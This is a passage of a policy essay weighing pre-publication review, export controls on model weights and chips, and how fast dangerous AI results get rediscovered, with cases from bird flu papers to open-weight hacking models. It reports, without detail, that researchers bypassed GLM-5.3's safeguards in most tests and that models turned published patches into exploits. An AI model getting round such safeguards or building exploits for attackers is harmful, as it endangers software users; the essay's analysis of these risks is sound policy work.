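The government also has other, less predictable ways to control models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, though it was not enforcing any list entry for weights. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a newer federal framework as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

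A future licensing requirement for model weights might also face a constitutional challenge. US courts have strongly protected publishers from having to get government permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

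### Controlling the chips instead

The November 2026 rule that removed entry 4E091 also tightened control over the chips used to train and run models. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

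Entry 4E091 would have closed part of this gap. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, in the National Law Review, explains that the entry came with a presumption that some cloud services would lead to an illegal export of the finished model. A cloud company training a large model for a Chinese customer would have had to worry about where the weights went. When the government dropped the rule, the gap appeared to reopen.

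The new rule applies to the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, rated at roughly 15,800 each. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers, are exempt from the licence requirement.

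This is a control on inputs. A Chinese developer can still read every American paper, but may have less computing power to apply what it reads. The control therefore fits well with leaving papers unrestricted, except when a paper shows how to do more with the same computing power.

Chip controls are also among the few tools left once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at that point, but only "at the right chokepoints". This matters because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

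A smaller open model may run on a single computer, far below any threshold for chips. If researchers find an easy way to make such a model help with cyberattacks, its developer can't stop misuse by closing accounts. The researchers could still delay their paper and warn the likely targets, but a policy that controlled only models would give them no reason to do so.

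## Can reviewers recognise dangerous research early?

Researchers can delay a paper and warn the likely targets only if someone notices the danger before the paper comes out. Supporters of pre-publication review must therefore believe that reviewers can find most dangerous papers in time without stopping too many harmless ones. Supporters of open research need only believe that reviewers would make enough mistakes for the delays to do more harm than they prevent. People who would control models instead of papers must believe that tests can reveal a model's abilities before its developer releases it.

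There is very little direct evidence about how well reviewers recognise dangerous AI research. Most of what we know comes from biology, where governments and journals have tried for more than twenty years to identify dangerous papers.

### Screening papers with software

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, and the University of Illinois tested whether software could find biology papers that needed an expert's attention (Caswell, Ting and colleagues, 2019, *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*). They started with 272 abstracts of biomedical papers, which experts had labelled as raising no dual-use concern, a potential concern or a definite concern. The team merged the last two groups.

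The software treated each abstract as a "bag of words", ignoring word order. A word scored highly if it occurred often in that abstract but in few of the others. The team trained four standard types of classifier on these scores. In two of them, the team gave sensitive abstracts three times the weight of harmless ones, because it preferred sending an expert some harmless papers to missing a dangerous one.

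The team then split the abstracts into five groups, trained each classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The two best classifiers caught about 90% of the sensitive abstracts. Caswell and colleagues called this "90% accuracy" on their poster, but it is only the detection rate. The best version of one classifier, which combines the votes of 100 small decision trees, caught 94% of the sensitive abstracts and wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless ones.

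The experts had also supplied a list of keywords they associated with dual-use research, including "toxin" and "virulence factor" as well as everyday words such as "improve" and "increase". The best classifier did just as well when the team deleted every keyword from the abstracts. When the team kept only the keywords, the classifier caught about 86% of the sensitive abstracts and wrongly flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. The team hadn't yet worked out which other words mattered or why, but a laboratory that only searched manuscripts for a list of worrying terms would probably do worse than one that used the whole text.

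The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a modern language model can read a whole passage and apply written criteria without labelled examples. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers. They narrowed these to 2,361 by searching for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and for related terms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000 and scored each paper three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more harmful. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

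The team didn't check the results against expert judgement on a large scale, so they aren't a count of dangerous papers. One flagged paper was about how bat coronaviruses might spread to people, which public-health officials need to know. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. They were consistent enough for exploratory work on only eight of the 17 criteria, and met the usual standard for firm conclusions on none. The choice of model affected the scores even more. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16, while a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI gave them 0.19. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a laboratory would still have to test its screening model against human experts before trusting it.

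The method would be of little use for AI research. The team checked the model on 500 random preprints from a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Their scores averaged 0.001, which the team took as a sign that the model didn't flag irrelevant papers. But a paper on a much cheaper way to train protein-design models would probably also score close to zero, and the first search would exclude it unless its abstract named a pathogen.

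### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if dangerous papers are rare. The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of papers that are dangerous (p), the share of those that the check catches (s), and the share of harmless papers that it passes (c).

Share of flags that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Suppose a check correctly classifies 90% of sensitive papers and 90% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for Los Alamos and Livermore, assuming that the papers they sent to the Pentagon's review office in 2024 were all sensitive and their other papers were harmless. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows how many of the laboratories' papers were sensitive.

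| | 94 sensitive papers in 12,263 | 96 sensitive papers in 1,202 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive papers caught | 85 | 86 |
| Sensitive papers missed | 9 | 10 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 1,217 | 111 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.5% | 44% |

The same check's flags are correct almost seven times as often in the second column, only because sensitive papers make up a larger share of the total. With the Sandia team's best result, a 94% detection rate and a 28% false-alarm rate, only 2.5% of flags in the first column would be correct. For half of them to be correct, a check that caught 90% of sensitive papers could wrongly flag only about 0.7% of harmless ones. If one AI paper in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the flags from the 90% check would be correct.

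Whether this matters depends on what happens to a flagged paper. If a specialist spends an hour on each, screening is worthwhile, because the 1,302 flags in the first column take less than a year of one person's time and nobody has to read the other 10,961 papers. If each flag triggers a 90-day hold, the laboratory delays 1,217 harmless papers to catch 85 sensitive ones, and its scientists would be right to complain.

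A second check of the same quality, applied only to flagged papers, would raise the share of correct flags from 6.5% to about 38%, though it would also miss another eight or nine sensitive papers. These figures assume the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because alarming vocabulary could cause both to wrongly flag the same paper. A company could also screen only papers from projects that a colleague had already marked yellow or red. Sensitive papers would be more common in that group, but the company would miss any from green projects.

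### Testing the Risk Matrix on known results

Under the Risk Matrix, a specialist compares the work with written criteria. One way to test the AI criteria is to apply the 2026 edition to results whose importance is now clear. Two of the examples below are published papers from outside the national laboratories, and the third is hypothetical. All three involve research that is important but not necessarily dangerous, so the test can show only whether the criteria would draw a reviewer's attention to important work.

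The first is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer. It was about machine translation. Its larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and translated English into German better than any earlier system. Translation isn't one of the matrix's six areas, the training data was public and researchers ordinarily publish such work, so a reviewer would have had good reason to mark the paper green.

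The yellow column does have an entry for new neural-network designs. The Department of Energy says they must be "applicable to" a yellow field and promise savings in size, time, data or energy "with significant economic interest". The transformer did cut training costs, and its inventors hoped to use it for images, audio and video. But the paper didn't mention biology, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, only showed how much the same mechanism could do there about three years later. An imaginative reviewer in 2017 could have chosen yellow, but to be consistent they would have had to choose it for many other efficient designs, most of which never became important.

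DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model would have raised a similar problem. It showed that a language model could learn to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. During training, one version's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This looks like a sudden advance, but the matrix lists suggested controls for such advances only in its own topical areas, which don't include competition mathematics.

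A reviewer might have worried more about another part of the paper. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had helped to answer. The one with 32 billion parameters did much better than a model of the same size that had itself learned by trial and error. The matrix has a yellow entry for "data distillation techniques" that should make derived models about ten times cheaper to build. A reviewer could have applied it here, but only after deciding that the technique was relevant to a yellow field. "Data distillation" can also mean condensing a dataset, which isn't what DeepSeek did.

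Reviewers would recognise the possible danger in the third example mainly from its field of application. Suppose a developer finds that its general-purpose language model can design new proteins, and laboratory tests show that some of them bind to their intended targets.

The biology tables cover this kind of work directly. Designing a binding protein for "pre-commercial research" appears to be green. Optimising the best proteins at commercial scale and doing applied research on treatments intended for clinical trials are both yellow. A reviewer could therefore mark the developer's designs green and review them again if a company turned one into a drug.

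But these entries cover the proteins. The matrix is less clear about the discovery that a general-purpose model could design them, which would matter more to someone worried about misuse. A laboratory demonstration of a "disruptive" method in synthetic biology can be yellow if it could have a significant economic or national-security impact. The appendix also warns that AI can reduce the skill and time needed to create pathogens and toxins, but it doesn't specify how much of a reduction should change a project's colour, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree.

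### The bird flu papers of 2011 to 2013

Experts can disagree about a paper even when the danger is obvious. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how flu might behave in people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The groups wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in birds.

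The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both projects, but the dispute over publishing the details began only after the experiments were finished. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review them.

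In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. It could only give advice, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

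The board met again in late March, with revised manuscripts and more information from the researchers. Fouchier had explained, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. This time the board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

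The board may have learned that the viruses were less dangerous than it had thought. But the government had also failed to find a workable way to share the details with selected scientists, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information laws. Without one, publishing a redacted paper was much less attractive. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the decision, complained that officials had planned the meeting to produce this result. So the reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong or the second right.

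The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science*, because European rules controlled technology related to the virus. He threatened to submit it without one, then applied under protest and received the licence within days, in April 2012. Erasmus challenged the requirement, but in September 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemptions for basic research and public information didn't apply. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. In Japan, submitting a paper to a journal doesn't require a licence.

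The reviewers had far more to go on than a reader of the transformer paper had in 2017. Many were specialists, and they had complete manuscripts about a well-known virus with an obvious way to cause harm. They still reversed their advice within about three months, and a third of those voting disagreed with the final decision on Fouchier's paper. The experiments had also already been done, so it was too late to choose safer ones.

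### US biology policy since the bird flu papers

The US government responded by trying to catch dangerous research earlier. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to review the biology research they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. That year it also paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. It ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a process for reviewing the riskiest projects before funding them.

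A 2024 policy combined these rules and also covered publication. According to *New USG DURC policy*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, the options ranged from redacting key data to not sharing the results. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or evade detection, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that might produce one of these outcomes must go to a new independent review body, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals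 fall into either group, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

The policy describes this as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". A list is easy to check but misses new pathogens until someone adds them. A risk-based test can cover them, but it requires scientists to predict their results. A project needs review if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", which is not a numerical threshold. If the research becomes dangerous after it starts, the scientists must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

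That gives scientists a strong reason to report borderline work, which could swamp the review body with harmless projects. The pause that began in 2025 may already be an example. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that officials had halted 40 projects, about half of them involving tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, worries that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Other experts say in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the United States less prepared for an outbreak.

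According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials had already flagged stay on hold until the new system is running. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027 to issue their guidance.

The policy places much lighter demands on publishers. It suggests, but doesn't require, that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Its main checks come before the experiment, when scientists can still change the design.

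The policy also treats computer work differently from laboratory work. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but a proposal to make the agent is covered if it meets the definition of dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use. This makes some sense, because someone still has to turn a dangerous design into a living organism, and a reviewer can step in before that happens. But a program for breaking into computers can be used without being turned into anything physical.

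### Why AI is harder to judge than batteries or accelerators

In some of the matrix's other areas, reviewers can measure how close a technology is to becoming sensitive. In quantum computing, for example, research on basic operations is green while their error rate is above one in 100,000. The best machines in 2025 made about one error in 1,000 operations, a hundred times too many to reach the yellow range. In battery research, a material for electric vehicles becomes yellow when a small test cell made with it matches the best commercial cells and keeps working over 300 charging cycles. Accelerator systems can become yellow once they are within five years of a market. The AI tables have no comparable figures and use only the flexible term "order of magnitude".

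Reviewers can also predict the uses of a battery or an accelerator more easily than those of an AI training method. A better battery might go into a car or a military drone, but it still stores electricity, so a specialist can list most of its likely uses. No single specialist understands everything a better training method could improve, which might include a translator, a protein-design program and a hacking tool. Under the matrix, experts in each field review the applications in that field, which works only if someone can identify the relevant fields.

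Reviewers of a battery project also have time to change their minds. The matrix sets the yellow threshold early so that a laboratory can plan how to protect information and, if necessary, reassign staff from countries of risk before the project turns red. An AI method, however, can go from a promising experiment to a working product in one training run, so a review that waits for the technology to mature could easily come too late.

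Finally, even a model's developers may not know what it can do until they test it. Reviewers using the matrix are supposed to watch for models whose abilities go well beyond their training data, but nobody can identify those abilities from a description of the model. Testers may also miss an ability if they don't think of a task that would reveal it.

Danger is easier to recognise in a finished model than in a paper, which in this respect favours controlling models over reviewing papers. A tester can give a finished model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves, but a paper on a new training method may come out before anyone has built the model that would make it dangerous. When the transformer was introduced in 2017, a reviewer could have tested it only as a translator.

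## Does withholding buy time when code and weights can be copied?

Even if a reviewer recognises a dangerous result before publication, withholding it helps only if other people take a while to get the same result and someone uses that time to prepare. Supporters of pre-publication review think a delay of a few months is often achievable and worth having, while supporters of open research expect somebody else to publish the result anyway. People who would control models instead of papers can accept that the ideas will spread, but their approach depends on keeping the weights from attackers.

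A national laboratory has an advantage here because much of what it screens describes hardware, and someone who reads about a better accelerator still has to build one.

### From knowledge to use

The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, shows how much work it can take to put a design to use. It spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter kind of uranium, which bombs need, from the heavier kind. Each machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links a great many. A government with a complete set of drawings would still need uranium, strong materials for the rotors, precision machine tools, a plant, and engineers to keep it running. Pakistan had obtained European centrifuge designs by the mid-1970s but didn't produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s.

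Each of these needs gives other countries a chance to notice or interfere. Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty controls nuclear materials and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or use them, such as enrichment plants. It doesn't control steel and screws, which a bomb-maker also needs. Inspectors measure the nuclear material at declared sites and compare it with what the country says it has. In 1997, after the discovery of secret weapons programmes, a new protocol gave them more power to look for undeclared work. Countries have still cheated, but inspectors have a physical material to measure.

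AI has no single equivalent, because a recipient of a training method and a recipient of finished weights start from very different places.

| What the recipient needs | Centrifuge drawings | Published training method | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium, rotor materials | Training data | None |
| Factories or machines | Precision workshops and an enrichment plant | A large cluster of AI chips | Enough chips to run the model |
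| Skilled people | Engineers to build and run the plant | Researchers who can fill in what the paper omits | Someone who can install software; more skill to retrain the model |
| To make a second copy | Build more machines | Copy the weights from the first training run | Copy a file |
| Where others can still step in | Exports, inspections, the plant itself | Chip sales and cloud computing | Hardware, if the model needs a lot of it |

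Chip controls can slow down someone who has only the research paper, much as export controls slow down someone who has only the drawings for a bomb. But once one group has trained a model and posted the weights, nobody else has to repeat the training, whereas every bomb needs its own enriched uranium.

Running the model also gets cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested recent open models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The closed models used for comparison cost about $85.

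A developer can't recall weights after releasing them. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the power to ban users or withdraw the model, because people can copy the file, share it and run it where nobody can monitor them. Taking down the download page doesn't affect those copies, and a corrected version helps only if users install it. A licensing rule like the abandoned US entry 4E091 would have had the same limit, since it could only have stopped weights from leaving in the first place.

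A hold on weights therefore has to do all its work before the release.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a group holds back a result for T months. Assume that other groups are equally likely to rediscover it in any given month, however long they have already been looking, and that on average this takes M months. The chance that nobody has found it after t months is then e^(−t/M). Adding up that chance over the whole hold gives the expected head start, meaning the average time until either a rediscovery or the end of the hold, whichever comes sooner:

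Expected head start = M(1 − e^(−T/M))

| Mean time to rediscovery (M) | Head start from a 3-month hold | Head start from a 12-month hold | Chance that a six-month repair finishes before rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.95 months | 1.0 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 5.2 months | 37% |
| 60 months | 2.9 months | 10.9 months | 90% |

The last column assumes a hold of at least six months. A 90-day hold loses little to rediscovery when M is six months or more, but it ends before a six-month repair is finished.

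The average head start cannot exceed M, however long the hold. Extending a hold from one year to two adds only about three weeks to that average if M is six months, but nearly nine months if M is 60 months. Long holds are therefore worth considering only for results that others are unlikely to find.

M also depends on how many groups are looking. If ten groups work independently and each would take 60 months on average, the first to succeed will take six on average. If eight of the ten agree to hold back the same kind of result, only two might still release it, so M rises to 30 months and the expected head start from a 12-month hold rises from 5.2 to 9.9 months. A hold by a single company therefore gains much less time than a rule that most of the field follows.

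The model leaves out theft and accidental leaks. If one of these would expose the result after 12 months on average, and M is 60, the combined risk of exposure and rediscovery is the same as if M were 10. The expected head start from a 12-month hold drops from 10.9 months to 7.0, and the chance of finishing the repair in time drops from 90% to 55%. For a result that is hard to rediscover, good security could matter more than the length of the hold.

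The model also treats every rediscovery alike. A university group that finds the result will probably publish it, so defenders will learn of the danger along with everyone else. A hostile government might say nothing, and the hold would then continue to keep the result from defenders but not from the attacker. This is another reason to warn defenders privately at the start.

The rate of rediscovery also isn't really constant, since news that something is possible can prompt other people to look for it. Willison recounts a dispute from September 2026 in which two mathematicians had worked on a problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI models, before a breakthrough on 15 August. They heard that OpenAI had picked up a rumour of a major result at Anthropic. When they got in touch, they learned that an OpenAI team was working on a related problem with a similar approach. The team turned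 out to have sent its first prompt only days earlier. This could be a coincidence, but if rumours do have this effect, a company that announces it is withholding something "too dangerous to publish" would shorten its own head start.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For weights, the best available evidence on M is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable model that anyone can download. Estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and ten months:

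- On hacking tasks, AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.
- On an index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
- On a version of that index for hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.
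- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier when it tested the model in April 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The last result suggests that the shorter estimates are somewhat too short. Developers can practise for public tests, and a model that does well on familiar questions may do worse on new ones. AISI's results also varied with the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises, but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer such tests, but a real attacker would also need to chain many steps together.

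These figures measure how long the public waits for a free copy, which is not exactly M, because a rival company may match a closed model much sooner. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its hacking-capable model, on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. So another company had made a comparable leap within about two weeks, though it did not release the weights.

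The first open-weight model with similar skills took longer to appear. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai judged the model so good at exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and let selected security partners try it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

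Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag is measured back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders roughly five months, or somewhat more.

Some of them used the time well. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to the model, about as many as in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla is unusually well equipped to fix bugs. In November, only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had a recorded fix, so five months was far too little time for many maintainers.

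Z.ai's two-week hold looks very short by comparison. That could be enough time to find an embarrassing weakness in a model's safeguards, but few software makers could find a flaw, fix it and distribute the repair that quickly.

### How quickly others copy or rediscover a method

When a developer publishes a method but withholds the weights, others can try to rebuild the model. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same and that publishing only part of the work was futile.

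Developers can keep the method secret too, but that may not delay others much longer. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it was trained. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1, including the weights and a description of its training. Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's method, though it knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort.

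The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how fast rediscovery can be when several companies have similar AI systems. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to n. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

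On 16 October, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that breaks the supposed limit, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The model needed 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words, and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its paper within about a day. If Anthropic had planned to withhold the result for a year, OpenAI's announcement would have ended its head start after ten days.

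Other people quickly found simpler proofs. By 28 October, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) pointed to two, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler one. These authors already knew that the hypothesis was false, so their speed is evidence about how fast people build on a published result, not about M.

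Nobody would have had a security reason to withhold this algorithm. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is no better than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also addresses a famous problem that both companies had reason to attempt, whereas a dangerous technique in an obscure area of biology might attract nobody for years.

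Still, the 27 years without a refutation would have misled a reviewer into estimating M in decades. Then AI systems at two companies became good enough at about the same time, and M fell to days. The two companies have also separately found weaknesses in cryptography, where the stakes are much higher. To estimate M, a reviewer should probably ask which other groups have a model as good as the one that made the discovery, rather than how long people have been working on the problem.

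Publicly available models can have the same effect. On 23 July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and eighteen minutes apart. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* explains that the teams had worked separately from the same talk and the same AI model, and that both credited the model with the central idea. Scientific American identified the model as OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Withholding either paper would have delayed the result's publication by at most about three hours. A company that sells access to a model can't expect to keep secret for long what any customer can get from it by asking the right question.

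### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Even a reliable head start is useful only if publication would have helped attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge this. It considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers, and whether they could understand and apply it if it were published. It considers the same factors for defenders, as well as how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

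Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight mainly helps strong groups that nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those that can't afford the training. A reviewer who released the paper but withheld the weights would therefore be protecting against poorer attackers, not against a government with its own researchers and chips.

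Shevlane and Dafoe use these questions to explain why fields have different publishing habits. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, since the software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it online. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint is worse, because it helps a country make nuclear bombs but doesn't help its neighbours defend against them.

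Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would be like flaws in locks, which are hard to patch. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The two researchers tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction" of AI cases, but accepted that the other benefits of open science might still justify publishing.

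Delaying publication helps most when it allows time to finish a repair. After a 90-day hold on a voice-cloning method, people would be about as easy to fool as before.

By 2026, software had become a harder case than expected. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before the update reaches all its users. An attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them on its own. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

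Most criminals didn't have access to that model, but they do have access to GLM-5.3. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI has widened the Goldilocks zone to include people who could never have understood the fix themselves. Mozilla might remedy this by keeping the details of a fix private until the update ships. A delay of a few days or weeks would prevent most of the danger, though it would be awkward for a project that develops its software in the open.

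The GLM-5.3 weights are harder to judge because they can help defenders as well as attackers, and defenders can download them, adapt them and run them privately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points fit the framework, since Hugging Face has the engineers to use a new model immediately, while a hospital usually has to wait for someone else to produce a fix and then find time to install it.

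A method that made training ten times cheaper would do poorly on most of these questions. It gives defenders no flaw to repair, while attackers with some chips could use it for many purposes. However, M may be short because several well-equipped companies are looking for such methods, which would weaken the case for withholding it.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this reasoning. They don't think a researcher should justify publishing by saying that another researcher soon will, because everyone could use the same excuse. They would ask what rule the whole field should follow. That is a fair answer to a company that wants to publish, and it matches the earlier calculation in which eight of ten groups agreed to wait. It works less well if the remaining two groups are in countries that won't join the agreement.

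### Reasons why a hold might last longer

The fast cases could make withholding look less effective than it is. Closed models have kept a lead even though anyone can read thousands of papers on how to train them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI analysis in which Chinese models have improved since early 2025 but have consistently stayed behind American ones. The followers must lack something that the published papers don't contain.

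Part of the delay probably comes from know-how. A paper describes the training run that worked, not the dozens that failed, and an experienced team knows how to clean the data and what to do when a run goes wrong. People learn much of this by doing it, as with centrifuges, but employees can still take it with them when they change jobs.

Followers may also depend on access to the leaders' models. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if the American models refused to write exploits, leaving few answers to copy. Restricting access could then slow rivals as well as criminals. But according to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking in controlled environments, which doesn't require another model's answers.

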